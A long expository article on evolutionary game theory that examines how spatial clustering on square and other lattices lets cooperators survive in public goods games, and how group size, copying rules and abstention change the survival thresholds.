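# Spatial reciprocity on square lattices and cooperation in large groups

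## The public goods game on a square lattice

Spatial reciprocity is the advantage that cooperators gain by clustering in space, because their contributions then go mostly to other cooperators. The idea comes from evolutionary game theory, which studies how strategies spread through a population when individuals inherit or copy the successful ones. Researchers first studied it in encounters between two players, but much cooperation happens in groups. In *Evolutionary dynamics of group interactions on structured populations*, Perc, Gómez-Gardeñes and colleagues (2013) give the example of microbes that reduce their own fitness by releasing a chemical that benefits the whole colony, including the microbes that don't produce it. In *Group-size effects on the evolution of cooperation in the spatial public goods game*, Szolnoki and Perc (2011) mention taxes, health insurance and pensions as examples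 of group cooperation.

The usual model of such cases is the public goods game, in which group members can contribute to a common pool that is multiplied and divided equally among all of them, whether or not they contributed. When the players sit on a square lattice and interact in groups of five, cooperators can survive under conditions that would eliminate them in a population without spatial structure. It is less clear whether the lattice still protects them in groups of nine or of several hundred, and the answer depends on details of the model that seem minor at first.

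### The game and its dilemma

A public goods game has G players, who decide at the same moment whether to contribute. A cooperator pays one unit into the common pool and a defector pays nothing. The pool then grows by a synergy factor r, which is greater than 1, and all G members take equal shares. If n of them contributed, the payoffs, as Takiguchi and Nemoto (2026), in *Approximate master equations for the spatial public goods game*, write them, are:

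- cooperator: r·n/G − 1
- defector: r·n/G

The review *Statistical physics of human cooperation* (2017) describes a typical laboratory version of the game, in which four people each start with an endowment and choose how much of it to give, and the experimenter might double the contributions before dividing them.

If three of five players contribute 1 unit each and r = 3, the pool of 3 units grows to 9 and each player receives 1.8. The two defectors keep all of this, while the three cooperators net 0.8 after subtracting their contribution. The table shows a single player's payoffs from contributing and from defecting, for each number of contributors among the other four.

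| Contributors among the other four | Payoff from contributing | Payoff from defecting |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.4 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 2.4 |

A player earns 0.4 more by defecting in every row, because a contributed unit becomes three units that five people divide, so the contributor gets back only 0.6. This per-capita return, r/G, is less than 1 whenever r is below G, and contributing then lowers a player's payoff by 1 − r/G whatever the others do. Yet all five players earn 2 each if everyone contributes and nothing if everyone defects. *Public Goods Game on Complex Networks* (2026) states that the dilemma arises when r is smaller than the group size, and that the group's total payoff is highest when everyone contributes.

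A player who switches from contributing to defecting gains 1 − r/G, which becomes a loss once r exceeds G. But a defector always earns exactly 1 more than a cooperator in the same group, because both receive the same share and only the cooperator has contributed. With r = 6 and G = 5, for example, each player does better by contributing, yet the defectors in a group still earn more than the cooperators. How the groups form determines which of these two comparisons decides whether cooperation survives.

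The reference case is the well-mixed population, in which groups form at random and a cooperator's position gives it no protection. Let x be the fraction of cooperators. Whatever its strategy, a player meets G − 1 random others, of whom (G − 1)x cooperate on average. A cooperator therefore expects r[(G − 1)x + 1]/G − 1 and a defector expects r(G − 1)x/G. The cooperator's advantage is the difference, r/G − 1, which does not depend on x. In the replicator equation, the standard equation for such populations, which Perc and colleagues review, x changes at the rate x(1 − x) times this advantage. From any starting mixture, cooperators die out if r < G and take over if r > G, so the two strategies never coexist stably.

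Flores, Amaral and colleagues (2022), in *Cooperation in regular lattices*, checked this by simulation. They gave each player a new random set of G − 1 partners at every time step, and cooperators survived only for r > G. When they also placed the two players being compared in each other's groups, cooperators died out even above r = G, because the defector always benefited from at least one cooperator's contributions. Takiguchi and Nemoto make the same assumption in their well-mixed calculation, and cooperators again die out at every r. The threshold r = G therefore holds when each player's group is drawn independently. It is still the usual benchmark, because if cooperators survive on a lattice at some r below G, their positions must be helping them.

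### Players with fixed places

Each site of an L × L square lattice holds one player. The edges are periodic, so a player at the right-hand edge has a neighbour at the left-hand edge, and a player in the top row has one in the bottom row. Every site therefore has the same arrangement of neighbours.

Two definitions of a neighbour are common. The von Neumann neighbourhood consists of the four nearest sites (up, down, left and right), which together with the player at the centre make a group of size G = 5. The Moore neighbourhood adds the four diagonal sites, making G = 9.

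Each player is at the centre of one group, called the player's focal group, and also belongs to the groups centred on each neighbour. A player with k neighbours thus takes part in k + 1 = G games, as Wang and Szolnoki (2023) explain in *Inertia in spatial public goods games under weak selection*. The groups overlap heavily. With von Neumann neighbourhoods, a player's five games involve 12 other players, the four nearest and eight more two steps away. With Moore neighbourhoods, the nine games involve 24 others, who fill the rest of the five-by-five block around the player.

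In the standard model, a player's accumulated payoff is the sum over all G games, and a cooperator contributes one unit to each. With r = 3 and groups of five, as before, a cooperator surrounded by defectors is the only contributor in each of its five groups, so it loses 0.4 in each and ends with −2. The four defectors next to it each share two groups with it and collect 1.2. A cooperator deep inside a solid block of cooperators earns 2 in each game, or 10 in total. Cooperators therefore do far better together than apart, but they still have an incentive to defect, because a single defector in the middle of that block would earn 12.

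Some studies compute payoffs differently. Wang and Szolnoki average over the G groups, which only divides all payoffs by the same number. Takiguchi and Nemoto count only the focal group, as do Flores and colleagues in one of their two versions. This is a more serious change, because a player's payoff then no longer depends on players two steps away. The summed version is still used. *LMFPPO-UBP* (2026), a study of learning programs, adopts it with the von Neumann neighbourhood, periodic edges and five overlapping groups.

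Perc and colleagues concede that lattices look little like real social networks, but recommend them as a starting point because no player has a better position than another. *Probabilistic sharing solves the problem of costly punishment* (2014) goes further and holds that the square lattice is enough to reveal all the relevant outcomes, especially for group games. That seems too strong if the level of cooperation matters. When Flores and colleagues compared honeycomb, square, triangular and other lattices, the share of cooperators in the surviving mixture of strategies differed between them.

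### Copying a neighbour

Strategies change by imitation. From time to time a player looks at a strategy donor, in the simplest case one of its nearest neighbours, and either copies the donor's strategy or keeps its own. Call the player's own accumulated payoff P and the donor's Q. Under the Fermi rule, which takes its name from a function of the same shape in statistical physics, the probability of copying is

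W = 1 / (1 + exp[(P − Q)/K]).

If the payoffs are equal, the player copies the donor half the time. As the donor's advantage grows, the probability of copying rises smoothly towards 1. The noise K sets how steep the rise is. With K = 0.5, a player copies a donor who earned 1 more with probability 0.88 and a donor who earned 1 less with probability 0.12. The isolated cooperator from the earlier example, which earned −2 while its neighbour earned 1.2, would become a defector with probability above 0.99.

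Szolnoki, Perc and Szabó (2009), in *Topology independent impact of noise on cooperation in spatial public goods games*, include noise because payoffs vary unpredictably and players make mistakes when comparing them. As K approaches zero, a player always copies a better donor and never a worse one. As K grows without limit, payoffs lose all influence and the player in effect tosses a coin, as Hauert and Szabó (2005) put it in *Game theory and physics*. Other authors use the inverse of K, which they call the strength of selection. Because a sum over G games tends to grow with G, the same K would mean less noise in a larger group. Szolnoki and Perc therefore fix the ratio K/G at 0.1, which gives the K = 0.5 used above for groups of five.

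A simulation usually begins with equal numbers of cooperators and defectors placed at random. The program randomly picks a player and one of its possible donors, calculates each one's total payoff, and has the player copy the donor's strategy with probability W. One Monte Carlo step consists of L² such attempts, so each player has on average one chance to change. The program repeats these steps until the fraction of cooperators stops drifting. The run also ends if either strategy disappears, because imitation cannot bring back a strategy that nobody holds.

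The lattices have to be large because few cooperators remain close to the point of extinction, and on a small lattice chance can eliminate them when some would have survived in a larger population. Szolnoki and Perc ran simulations of up to ten million Monte Carlo steps on lattices with sides of 400 to 1,600 sites, or up to 2.56 million players.

### Clusters, and why size should matter

Martin Nowak and Robert May showed in 1992 that cooperation can survive when players have fixed positions. They used the prisoner's dilemma, a two-player game in which each player does better by defecting, although both would gain from mutual cooperation. *Effect of spatial structure on the evolution of cooperation* (Roca, Cuesta and Sánchez, 2008) describes their set-up, in which players on a square lattice played against their eight neighbours. Two cooperators earned 1 each, a defector facing a cooperator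 earned between 1 and 2, and the remaining outcomes gave zero or slightly less. All players then updated their strategies at the same time, each copying its most successful neighbour if that neighbour had done better than it had. In a well-mixed population, defectors would have taken over for all of these payoffs. On the lattice, cooperators formed clusters and earned enough from one another to survive, even with some defectors at the edge.

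In 1993 Huberman and Glance challenged this result by letting players update their strategies one at a time, which they thought more natural. Cooperation then disappeared for one of Nowak and May's payoff values. Nowak, Bonhoeffer and May replied a year later that space still benefited cooperation in a variety of settings, and most later studies of the prisoner's dilemma supported them on timing. But when Roca and colleagues systematically compared games, networks and copying rules, they found that the benefit in the prisoner's dilemma depended on the copying rule.

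The effect can also be small. Hauert and Szabó ran the prisoner's dilemma with four neighbours per player, using the Fermi rule at K = 0.1 and letting players revise their strategies one at a time. Cooperators lasted only while the cost of cooperating stayed below about 2.1 per cent of its net benefit. Below that threshold, gains inside clusters of cooperators made up for losses along their boundaries, as Nowak and May had described.

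In a group game, one would expect the margin to shrink as the groups grow. A cluster protects its members because their contributions benefit a few nearby people, most of whom also cooperate. Larger groups spread each contribution over more people at greater distances, and more of those people will be defectors. If a single group covered the entire lattice, everyone would share equally in every contribution and position would make no difference. In the online tutorial *Public goods games*, Hauert (2005) concluded that larger groups need a larger r because defectors exploit them more efficiently. Szolnoki and Perc report that researchers in the physics literature similarly assumed that very large groups would behave like a well-mixed population, because in the end everybody interacts with everybody.

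This expectation follows partly from arithmetic. A group of nine splits the pot among more people than a group of five, so the same r returns less of each contribution to the person who made it, and a larger group can need a higher r but a lower r/G. The substantive question is whether the lattice still lets cooperators survive when r is well below G, and whether that margin narrows or widens as G increases.

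### Surviving and taking over

Studies of this question report two thresholds. The survival threshold, r_c, is the synergy factor below which cooperators die out on a large simulated lattice at a given level of noise. Just above r_c, cooperators coexist with defectors, possibly as a small minority. Above a second, higher threshold, defectors die out. In a well-mixed population with independently drawn groups, both changes happen at r = G, so a range of r in which the two strategies coexist is a sign that spatial structure affects the outcome.

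The fixation threshold, r*, is defined for a different situation. One cooperator appears in a population of N − 1 defectors, and payoffs only very slightly affect which strategies players copy, a condition known as weak selection. If payoffs had no effect, every player's strategy would have the same chance of eventually filling the lattice, so the cooperator's would succeed with probability 1/N. The fixation threshold is the synergy factor above which the cooperator's strategy has a better chance than 1/N. On a lattice of 10,000 players, a lone cooperator's strategy still nearly always disappears when the synergy factor is above r*, because its chance of filling the lattice is only slightly better than 1 in 10,000.

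Researchers study r* largely because it is mathematically convenient. Wang, Li and Szolnoki (2026), in *The mathematical journey of spatial reciprocity*, note that weak selection permits exact solutions because payoffs can be treated as a small disturbance of random copying. Under stronger selection, computation grows exponentially except on a few special networks, so researchers must use simulation to find r_c.

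The population also behaves differently in the two regimes, as Wang and colleagues illustrate with a two-player game on a 100 × 100 lattice. At a selection strength of 0.01, the pattern resembles random drift and one strategy soon occupies every site, so there is no lasting mixture to measure. At 0.1, cooperators and defectors continue to coexist.

Takiguchi and Nemoto showed that noise alone can move a threshold considerably. They studied random networks in which everyone has four neighbours and earns only from the focal group, which always has five members. Without noise, cooperators survived from r = 2.5, half the group size. As K increased, this threshold rose towards r = 5, the well-mixed value, and the range of r in which cooperators and defectors coexist disappeared. A low r_c at K/G = 0.1 is therefore not evidence of a low r*, and comparing group sizes by r_c can give a different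 result from comparing them by r*.

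## Groups of five, seven and nine players, and two ways to measure difficulty

An early test of group size came from Hauert and Szabó (2003), in *Prisoner's Dilemma and Public Goods Games in Different Geometries*, who simulated groups of five, seven and nine. The groups of five and nine sat on a square lattice with von Neumann and Moore neighbourhoods. For groups of seven they used a honeycomb, in which each cell touches six others. (Flores and colleagues call that arrangement a triangular lattice, and keep "honeycomb" for one in which each player has three neighbours.)

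The lattices measured 200 × 200 sites and had periodic edges. At the start, 80 per cent of the players cooperated. Defectors do well in a random arrangement, so an even split could have wiped out the cooperators by chance. Each simulation ran for 5,000 Monte Carlo steps to settle and another 5,000 to measure the average outcome. Close to the thresholds, some runs used 300 × 300 lattices and took 10,000 steps to settle.

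Unlike the Fermi rule, the copying rule let a player switch only to a strategy that had earned more than its own. A randomly chosen player compared its score with its neighbours' and switched with a probability proportional to the difference. A player's score was its average payoff per game since it last changed strategy. After each decision, the player and its neighbours played one game and updated their scores.

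| Group size G | Neighbours | Cooperators survive above r = | Defectors die out above r = | Survival threshold ÷ G | Full-cooperation threshold ÷ G |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 (square) | 2.4 | 3.1 | 0.48 | 0.62 |
| 7 | 6 (honeycomb) | 2.75 | 3.75 | 0.39 | 0.54 |
| 9 | 8 (square) | 3.265 | 4.725 | 0.36 | 0.53 |

Hauert and Szabó reported the thresholds in r, and both rose with group size. The range of coexistence between them widened from 0.7 in groups of five to 1.46 in groups of nine. They concluded that cooperation becomes harder to establish as groups grow.

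### Dividing by group size

The last two columns divide the same thresholds by G and lead to the opposite conclusion, that cooperators in the larger groups withstood a stronger temptation to defect. Between groups of five and groups of nine, the survival threshold rose by 36 per cent but group size rose by 80 per cent, so the per-capita return at which cooperators could just survive fell from 0.48 to 0.36. At the threshold, a contributor lost 52 per cent of each unit contributed in a group of five and 64 per cent in a group of nine.

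Both readings of the data are correct, but they hold different quantities fixed. The next table shows what happens to one contributed unit when a group of five with r = 3 grows to nine in each of two ways.

| | Return to the contributor | Contributor's net cost | Return to all the others | Total return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G = 5, r = 3 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 2.40 | 3.00 |
| G = 9, same r | 0.33 | 0.67 | 2.67 | 3.00 |
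| G = 9, same r/G (r = 5.4) | 0.60 | 0.40 | 4.80 | 5.40 |

At constant r, the contribution yields three units whatever the group size, so adding members reduces each person's share. At constant r/G, new members receive as much as existing ones without reducing their shares, so the total return grows with the group.

Everyday goods of both kinds exist. Oliver and Marwell (1988), in *The Paradox of Group Size in Collective Action*, imagine a university department whose members share all its computer terminals. If half the members want to work at any one time, ten people need five terminals and a hundred people need fifty. A $500 terminal improves its buyer's access by a tenth in the small department but by only a hundredth in the large one, so it is worth buying only for someone who values full access at more than $5,000 in the small department or $50,000 in the large one. This corresponds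 to constant r. Their opposite example is software they bought for their own research under a licence covering the whole computer. Other people's use of it took nothing from them, so they had no reason to keep it private, and the number of other users didn't affect whether it was worth buying. This corresponds to constant r/G, as does a bridge that never gets crowded. Oliver and Marwell add that most goods lie between the two extremes.

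The threshold in r therefore applies when more people divide the same total return, and in these simulations cooperation was harder to sustain in larger groups by this measure. The threshold in r/G applies when a good reaches more people at no loss to those who already have it, and by this measure larger groups did better. Outside simulations, Barcelo and Capraro (2014), in *Group size effect on cooperation in one-shot social dilemmas*, also found that people cooperated more in larger groups when the per-capita return stayed constant, and less when the total benefit stayed constant.

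Lattice researchers usually choose r/G. *Dynamical processes and emergent behaviors in multiplex networks* (2026) treats it as the game's single parameter, and *Perceptual Rationality* (2025) uses it to compare groups of three, four and five. One good reason to use it is that the well-mixed benchmark, r = G, becomes 1 for every group size. At the same r/G, each contribution produces more in total in a larger group, but this extra return doesn't change the benchmark, so any benefit from it must come from the lattice.

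Even so, r/G is not a neutral measure of difficulty. Hauert and Szabó show how to convert the public goods game into a prisoner's dilemma with many players, which suggests a third measure, the total gain to the other members divided by the contributor's net cost. At their survival thresholds, this ratio is about 3.7 in groups of five, 3.9 in groups of seven and 4.6 in groups of nine. Cooperators in larger groups could bear a greater net cost, but only if each unit of it brought more gain to others. The r/G column therefore does not support the general claim that larger groups favour cooperation.

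### Group size or number of neighbours?

In these simulations a player in a larger group also had more neighbours to copy, and the groups of seven were on a different lattice. Hauert and Szabó's games between pairs of players give some idea of the effect of extra neighbours, because the group size stayed at two. Cooperators survived above r = 1.675 when each player's partners and the players it could copy came from six neighbours, and above r = 1.735 when they came from eight. Hauert and Szabó suggest that clusters with more connections are more exposed to exploitation. If the same holds in larger groups, the extra neighbours made cooperation harder, and r/G fell from groups of seven to groups of nine despite them.

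In *Volunteering in Public Goods games*, Hauert (2005) varied the group size instead, drawing four of a player's eight neighbours at random for each game to make groups of five. Defectors died out above r = 3.68, compared with 4.725 when all nine played together. Dividing by group size gives 0.74 and 0.53, so groups of five are better for cooperation when measured by r, but groups of nine are again better when r is divided by group size. The match isn't perfect, because Hauert took each player's payoff from a single game rather than an average.

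Szolnoki and colleagues made a cleaner comparison with the Fermi rule. They compared games between pairs with games in groups of five on a square lattice, giving every player four neighbours and fixing K/G at 0.1 in both cases. Cooperators survived at a lower r/G in the groups of five, and the same was true at other noise levels. But the r/G needed to eliminate defectors was slightly higher, so by that criterion larger groups made cooperation harder whether difficulty is measured by r or r/G. Szolnoki and Perc later extended the comparison to groups of several hundred.

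The pattern also depends on the shape of the lattice. Flores and colleagues, using the Fermi rule with K = 0.1, found that lattices with larger groups needed a higher r to sustain cooperation. At equal r/G, however, two-dimensional lattices with more neighbours had more cooperators wherever cooperators and defectors coexisted. Groups of nine had the most, followed by groups of seven, five and four. A cubic lattice with groups of seven and a four-dimensional lattice with groups of nine did not fit this order, so group size alone cannot explain the differences.

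### Allowing players to abstain

Hauert and Szabó also ran a voluntary version of the game with a third strategy, abstaining. Players who abstain, called loners, neither contribute nor take a share, and receive a fixed income, set here at 0.8. Participants divide the pool among themselves, and a sole participant receives the loner's income. These simulations began with 40 per cent cooperators, 40 per cent loners and 20 per cent defectors.

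| Group size G | Survival threshold, compulsory game | Survival threshold, voluntary game | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.4 | 1.8 | 0.6 |
| 7 | 2.75 | 1.8 | 0.95 |
| 9 | 3.265 | 2.03 | 1.235 |

The reductions here are the differences between the thresholds. Hauert and Szabó print 1.35 for groups of seven, which doesn't fit their own figures. They probably subtracted 1.8 from the wrong threshold, 3.15, which is the value of r above which loners die out. Based on the 1.35, they suggested that the honeycomb gives cooperators additional help, but the corrected reductions increase with group size and don't support that suggestion.

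Abstention helps cooperation partly by shrinking the groups. With r = 2.5, a contributor in a group of nine gets back 0.28 of each unit they contribute if everyone takes part, 0.83 if only three do and 1.25 if only two do. The return exceeds the contribution once the number of participants falls below r. In a full group of five the return is already 0.5, so loners have less dilution to undo. Loners also occupy places at the edge of a cooperating cluster from which defectors could otherwise exploit it.

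Defectors still earn 1 more than cooperators in any group they share, however small. *Volunteering as Red Queen Mechanism for Co-operation in Public Goods Games* (Hauert, De Monte and colleagues, 2002) explains how cooperators can nonetheless do better on average, using two groups of ten with r = 5. In the first, eight cooperators earn 3 each and two defectors earn 4 each. In the second, two cooperators earn nothing and eight defectors earn 1 each. Across both groups, cooperators average 2.4 and defectors 1.6, because most cooperators are in the group with higher payoffs.

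The three strategies then replace one another in a cycle. Defectors exploit cooperators, loners do better than defectors who have nobody left to exploit, and cooperators can start again among loners, where groups are small. On a lattice, this cycle produces waves that travel across the population while all three strategies persist. Without a lattice, the cycle can end with only one strategy left. Stock, Valverde and colleagues (2024), in *Interplay of Reward and Size of Groups in the Optional Public Goods Game*, drew groups at random from finite populations and gave loners an income of 1. Loners took over at values of r up to about 2. In groups of eight with r near 3, the cycles continued for a while, but every run ended with a single strategy, and cooperators, defectors and loners were about equally likely to be the ones left.

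The larger reduction in larger groups may partly reflect a limit on how low the threshold can go. In a group made up entirely of cooperators, each member earns r − 1, which is less than the loner's 0.8 when r is below 1.8, so no group size could have a threshold below 1.8. Groups of five and seven both reached that limit, and groups of five might have had a larger reduction if loners earned less. The reductions divided by G are 0.12, 0.14 and 0.14, so groups of nine have no clear advantage over groups of seven.

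Cooperation can also survive without the population prospering. Where all three strategies coexisted in these groups, the average payoff stayed close to 0.8, roughly what everyone would have earned by abstaining. That is still much better than in the compulsory game at the same low r, where defectors take over and earn nothing.

### Thresholds under different copying rules

All the thresholds in the first table come from one copying rule, and other rules give very different numbers for the same groups. These are survival thresholds for groups of five on a square lattice with four neighbours per player. The last row comes from *Phase transitions and volunteering in spatial public goods games* (Szabó and Hauert, 2002).

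| Study | Payoff that players compare | Copying rule | Survival threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hauert and Szabó | average per game since the last change of strategy | only better strategies, in proportion to the difference | 2.4 |
| *Statistical physics of human cooperation* | sum over five groups | intermediate strength of selection | 3.74 |
| Szabó and Hauert | focal group only | Fermi rule, K = 0.1, with a small cost of switching | 4.526 |

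The highest of these values is nearly twice the lowest, a wider spread than Hauert and Szabó found between groups of five and groups of nine. A favourable noise level doesn't remove this spread. *Heterogeneous contributions can jeopardize cooperation in the Public Goods Game* (2023) reports a threshold of about 4.3 for the square lattice at the best intermediate level. The threshold for full cooperation also differs between studies, at 3.1 in Hauert and Szabó's simulations and 5.49 in *Statistical physics of human cooperation*, the latter above the well-mixed value of 5.

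The same thing happens with groups of nine. In Hauert, De Monte and colleagues' compulsory game, players added up their payoffs from nine games, and most of them updated at the same time. Cooperators survived above about r = 3.90 when players copied better neighbours with a probability proportional to the difference in payoff. When every player copied its most successful neighbour, the threshold was close to 3. Hauert and Szabó's threshold of 3.265 lies between the two.

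Comparing results obtained under different rules can therefore suggest almost any effect of group size. Szabó and Hauert's 4.526 for groups of five and Hauert and Szabó's 3.265 for groups of nine would together suggest that larger groups need a lower r, but the required r rose with group size when the rule stayed the same. The apparent benefit of abstaining is just as sensitive to mixing rules. With a loner's income of 1, abstention lowered the survival threshold from 4.526 to 2 in Szabó and Hauert's groups of five, and from about 3.90 to 2 in the groups of nine that Hauert, De Monte and colleagues studied. The smaller groups gained more here, the opposite of the 2003 simulations.

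## How shared groups protect the edge of a cooperating cluster

The copying rule changes the thresholds a good deal, but under all of these rules, whether a cluster grows or shrinks depends on the payoffs along its edge. A cooperator deep inside a cluster has only other cooperators to copy. At the edge, cooperators and defectors compare payoffs, and the cluster shrinks if the defectors there usually earn more.

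Players on either side of the boundary each belong to several groups, some of which they share. Flores and colleagues worked out how this overlap affects payoffs by treating all of a player's groups as one wide neighbourhood in which some players count more than others.

### Adding up the groups

With von Neumann neighbourhoods, a player's own contribution goes into all five of its games. The player to its right takes part in two of those games, the ones centred on each of the two players. A diagonal neighbour also takes part in two, because two sites lie next to both players and each of these is the centre of a group containing both. A player two steps away in a straight line shares only the group centred on the site between them. The number of shared games gives each site its weight:

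| | | 1 | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| | 2 | 2 | 2 | |
| 1 | 2 | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| | 2 | 2 | 2 | |
| | | 1 | | |

The weights sum to 25, which is five games with five places each. Each cooperator in this pattern adds r/5 times its weight to the accumulated payoff of the player in the middle. Let N2 be the number of cooperators on the eight sites of weight 2, and N1 the number on the four sites of weight 1. The player in the middle then earns:

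- as a cooperator: (r/5)(5 + 2·N2 + N1) − 5
- as a defector: (r/5)(2·N2 + N1)

A cooperator and the defector next to it are at the centres of different patterns, so they have different values of N2 and N1. Write ΔN2 for the cooperator's N2 minus the defector's, and ΔN1 for the same difference in N1. Setting the two payoffs equal gives the synergy factor at which the players break even:

r = G² / (G + 2·ΔN2 + ΔN1), with G = 5.

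If the denominator is positive, the cooperator earns more when r is above this value and the defector earns more when r is below it. A cooperator with no other cooperators nearby has N2 = 0, while the defector beside it has N2 = 1, because the cooperator is one of the defector's neighbours. The denominator is then 5 − 2 = 3, so the lone cooperator earns more than the defector only if r is above 25/3, or about 8.3, and at lower values any protection has to come from other cooperators.

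### A straight edge

Suppose cooperators occupy the left half of the lattice and defectors the right half. The table compares a cooperator on the edge with the defector directly opposite.

| | Edge cooperator | Adjacent defector | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own contributions | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Cooperators on sites of weight 2 | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Cooperators on sites of weight 1 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Total contributions in the player's five games | 18 | 7 | 11 |

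The edge cooperator and the neighboring defector earn the same when r is 25/11, or about 2.27, which is a per-capita return of 0.45. At r = 3 the cooperator earns 5.8 and the defector 4.2, even though the cooperator loses 0.4 on every unit it contributes. The cooperator's five games contain an average of 2.2 more contributions per game than the defector's, and its return from these extra contributions is more than it contributes.

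The number 11 is the sum of the weights in the cooperator's own column, which are 1, 2, 5, 2 and 1. Moving from the defector to the cooperator shifts the pattern of weights one column to the left. Both players benefit from cooperators in the two columns to their left, but only the cooperator also benefits from those in its own column.

Both 25/11 and the rule for larger groups below are calculated from the definition of the payoffs, not from simulations. They describe the cooperators' best case, a straight edge with only cooperators on one side and only defectors on the other. This arrangement gives a cooperator its largest lead over an adjacent defector because every site counts at least as much for the player on its own side of the boundary as for the other player. With von Neumann neighbourhoods and accumulated payoffs, no cooperator can earn more than an adjacent defector when r is below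 25/11. Hauert and Szabó's survival threshold of 2.4, for players who switched only to strategies that had earned more, is just above this value.

### Larger square groups

The same method works when each group is a block of s by s sites centred on one player, with s odd, so that G = s². Two players who are a columns and b rows apart share (s − a)(s − b) groups. For the Moore neighbourhood (s = 3), the weights are therefore 9 for the player itself, 6 for a player directly beside it, 4 for a diagonal neighbour, and so on down to 1 at the corners of the surrounding five-by-five block.

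On a straight edge, the cooperator's lead is again the weight of its own column:

s × [s + 2(s − 1) + 2(s − 2) + … + 2] = s × s² = s³.

Each of these contributions is worth r/G, and the cooperator contributes G units, one in each game. It earns more than the defector if (r/G)·s³ > G. Since G = s², this simplifies to r > s, so the synergy factor must exceed the square root of G. Equivalently, the per-capita return r/G must exceed 1/s.

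The edge cooperator's groups contain s more contributors on average than the defector's. The cooperator contributes 1 per game and gains s times r/G from the extra contributors. Larger groups have more extra contributors, so the cooperator can still earn more than the defector when each contribution returns less to each member. The required r still rises, because group size grows by a factor of s² while the number of extra contributors grows only by a factor of s.

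A cluster also has corners, where fewer cooperators surround each player. If cooperators fill one quarter of the lattice, the cooperator at the corner earns more than the defector beside it when r/G exceeds 2/(s + 1).

| Group size G | Straight edge, r | Straight edge, r/G | Corner, r | Corner, r/G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (von Neumann) | 2.27 | 0.45 | 3.13 | 0.63 |
| 9 (3 × 3) | 3 | 0.33 | 4.50 | 0.50 |
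| 25 (5 × 5) | 5 | 0.20 | 8.33 | 0.33 |
| 49 (7 × 7) | 7 | 0.14 | 12.25 | 0.25 |
| 121 (11 × 11) | 11 | 0.09 | 20.17 | 0.17 |

These values reproduce the pattern in Hauert and Szabó's simulations, in which larger groups needed a higher r but a lower r/G. The r needed at a corner also rises relative to that at a straight edge, from 1.5 times as high in groups of nine to more than 1.8 times in groups of 121.

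The calculation for a straight edge assumes a cluster large enough to fill the cooperator's side of the pattern. This requires a solid block s sites deep and 2s − 1 wide, which is 15 cooperators for groups of nine, 45 for groups of 25 and 231 for groups of 121. Larger groups therefore protect cooperators at a lower per-capita return only if the cooperators already form a larger cluster.

### Why real edges need a higher r

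A straight edge becomes uneven when a defector on the boundary copies the cooperator behind it. The new cooperator sticks out, with defectors on three sides. With groups of five, its five games contain 12 contributions, compared with 18 for a cooperator on the straight edge. The defectors to its left and right have 9 in theirs, because they benefit from the new cooperator as well as from the cluster. The new cooperator's lead over them is down to 3 contributions, so it earns more than they do only if r exceeds 25/3. At r = 3, it earns 2.2 and they each earn 5.4.

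If more cooperators appear beside it, they form an incomplete row along the edge. Once the row has at least three cooperators, the one at its end leads the next defector by 5 contributions, which is enough only above r = 5. Below that value, defectors can convert the row from its ends inward while the complete edge behind it converts more defectors. Whether the cluster grows or shrinks depends on which happens more often, and we can't determine that by comparing a single pair of players.

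Alfaro and Sanjuán (2023), in *Hamming distance as a measure of spatial chaos in evolutionary games*, simulated this game without noise for 90,000 players on a square lattice, with groups of five and accumulated payoffs. Ties between neighbours went to cooperation. The share of cooperators after 2,000 Monte Carlo steps was constant over long ranges of r and jumped at r = 25/7, 25/6, 5 and 25/3.

The staircase follows from the break-even formula. Without noise, only the order of two payoffs matters, and it changes only when r passes one of the formula's values. The four jumps correspond to leads of 7, 6, 5 and 3 contributions. At the first jump, r ≈ 3.57, Alfaro and Sanjuán identified a cooperator with 16 contributions in its five games next to a defector with 9. On a straight edge these numbers would be 18 and 7. Moving two contributions from the cooperator's games to the defector's raises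 the break-even value by 57 per cent, from 25/11 to 25/7.

### How many cooperators a cluster needs

To test how much cluster size matters, Flores and colleagues placed one cooperator among defectors, surrounded it with a chosen number of other cooperators, and recorded how often cooperation survived in 1,000 runs. They filled the nearest sites first, then the remaining sites with high weights, and finally those with low weights. The per-capita return was 0.8 (r = 4 in groups of five), and noise was almost zero.

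They repeated the experiment on a kagome lattice, a pattern of triangles that touch at their corners. Players there also have four neighbours and groups of five. Each neighbour has weight 3 and eight players further away have weight 1. The total is again 25, but more of it falls on the nearest four players than on the square lattice.

With two or fewer added cooperators, cooperation died out every time on both lattices. With three to five, it survived more often on the kagome lattice, and with six to twelve, it survived more often on the square lattice. On each lattice, the chance of survival stopped rising once the high-weight sites were full, which takes four cooperators on the kagome lattice and eight on the square lattice.

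The break-even formula shows how going from four to eight cooperators around a central one protects the cluster's edge on the square lattice. With four, the cluster is a plus sign. The cooperators at its tips earn 4.6 each, but the defectors in its four notches earn 4.8 because each is close to three cooperators. With eight, the cluster is a three-by-three block. A corner cooperator earns 5.4 and the defector next to it 4.0, while a cooperator in the middle of a side earns 7.8 and the defector opposite earns 5.6. Every cooperator on the boundary now earns more than the defectors next to it, and a ninth cooperator would only occupy a site that the block could take without it.

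When cooperation survived, it reached about 54 per cent of players on the square lattice and 22 per cent on the kagome lattice, whatever the size of the original cluster. A random start with equal numbers of cooperators and defectors led to the same levels. The size of the first clusters therefore determines whether cooperation gets established, but has little effect on how common it becomes. When only 10 per cent of players cooperated at the start, large clusters rarely formed by chance. Cooperation then died out on the square lattice but could still survive on the kagome lattice.

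### Comparing lattices

Flores and colleagues ran their main simulations on seven arrangements, with populations of between 8,000 and 30,000 players. Five were two-dimensional: the honeycomb lattice (G = 4), the square lattice with von Neumann neighbourhoods (G = 5), the kagome lattice (G = 5), the triangular lattice (G = 7) and the square lattice with Moore neighbourhoods (G = 9). The other two were a cubic lattice (G = 7) and its four-dimensional equivalent (G = 9). They simulated each arrangement both with payoffs from the focal group only and with accumulated payoffs. Each simulation ran for 100,000 Monte Carlo steps, and the results are averages over 100 runs.

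At the same r/G, accumulated payoffs generally led to more cooperation. Flores and colleagues attribute this to the cooperator's own contributions. If only the focal group counts, the unit a cooperator contributes returns r/5 to itself and r/5 to a neighboring defector, so the cooperator gains nothing over the defector. With accumulated payoffs, the cooperator's five units return r to itself and only 2r/5 to the defector.

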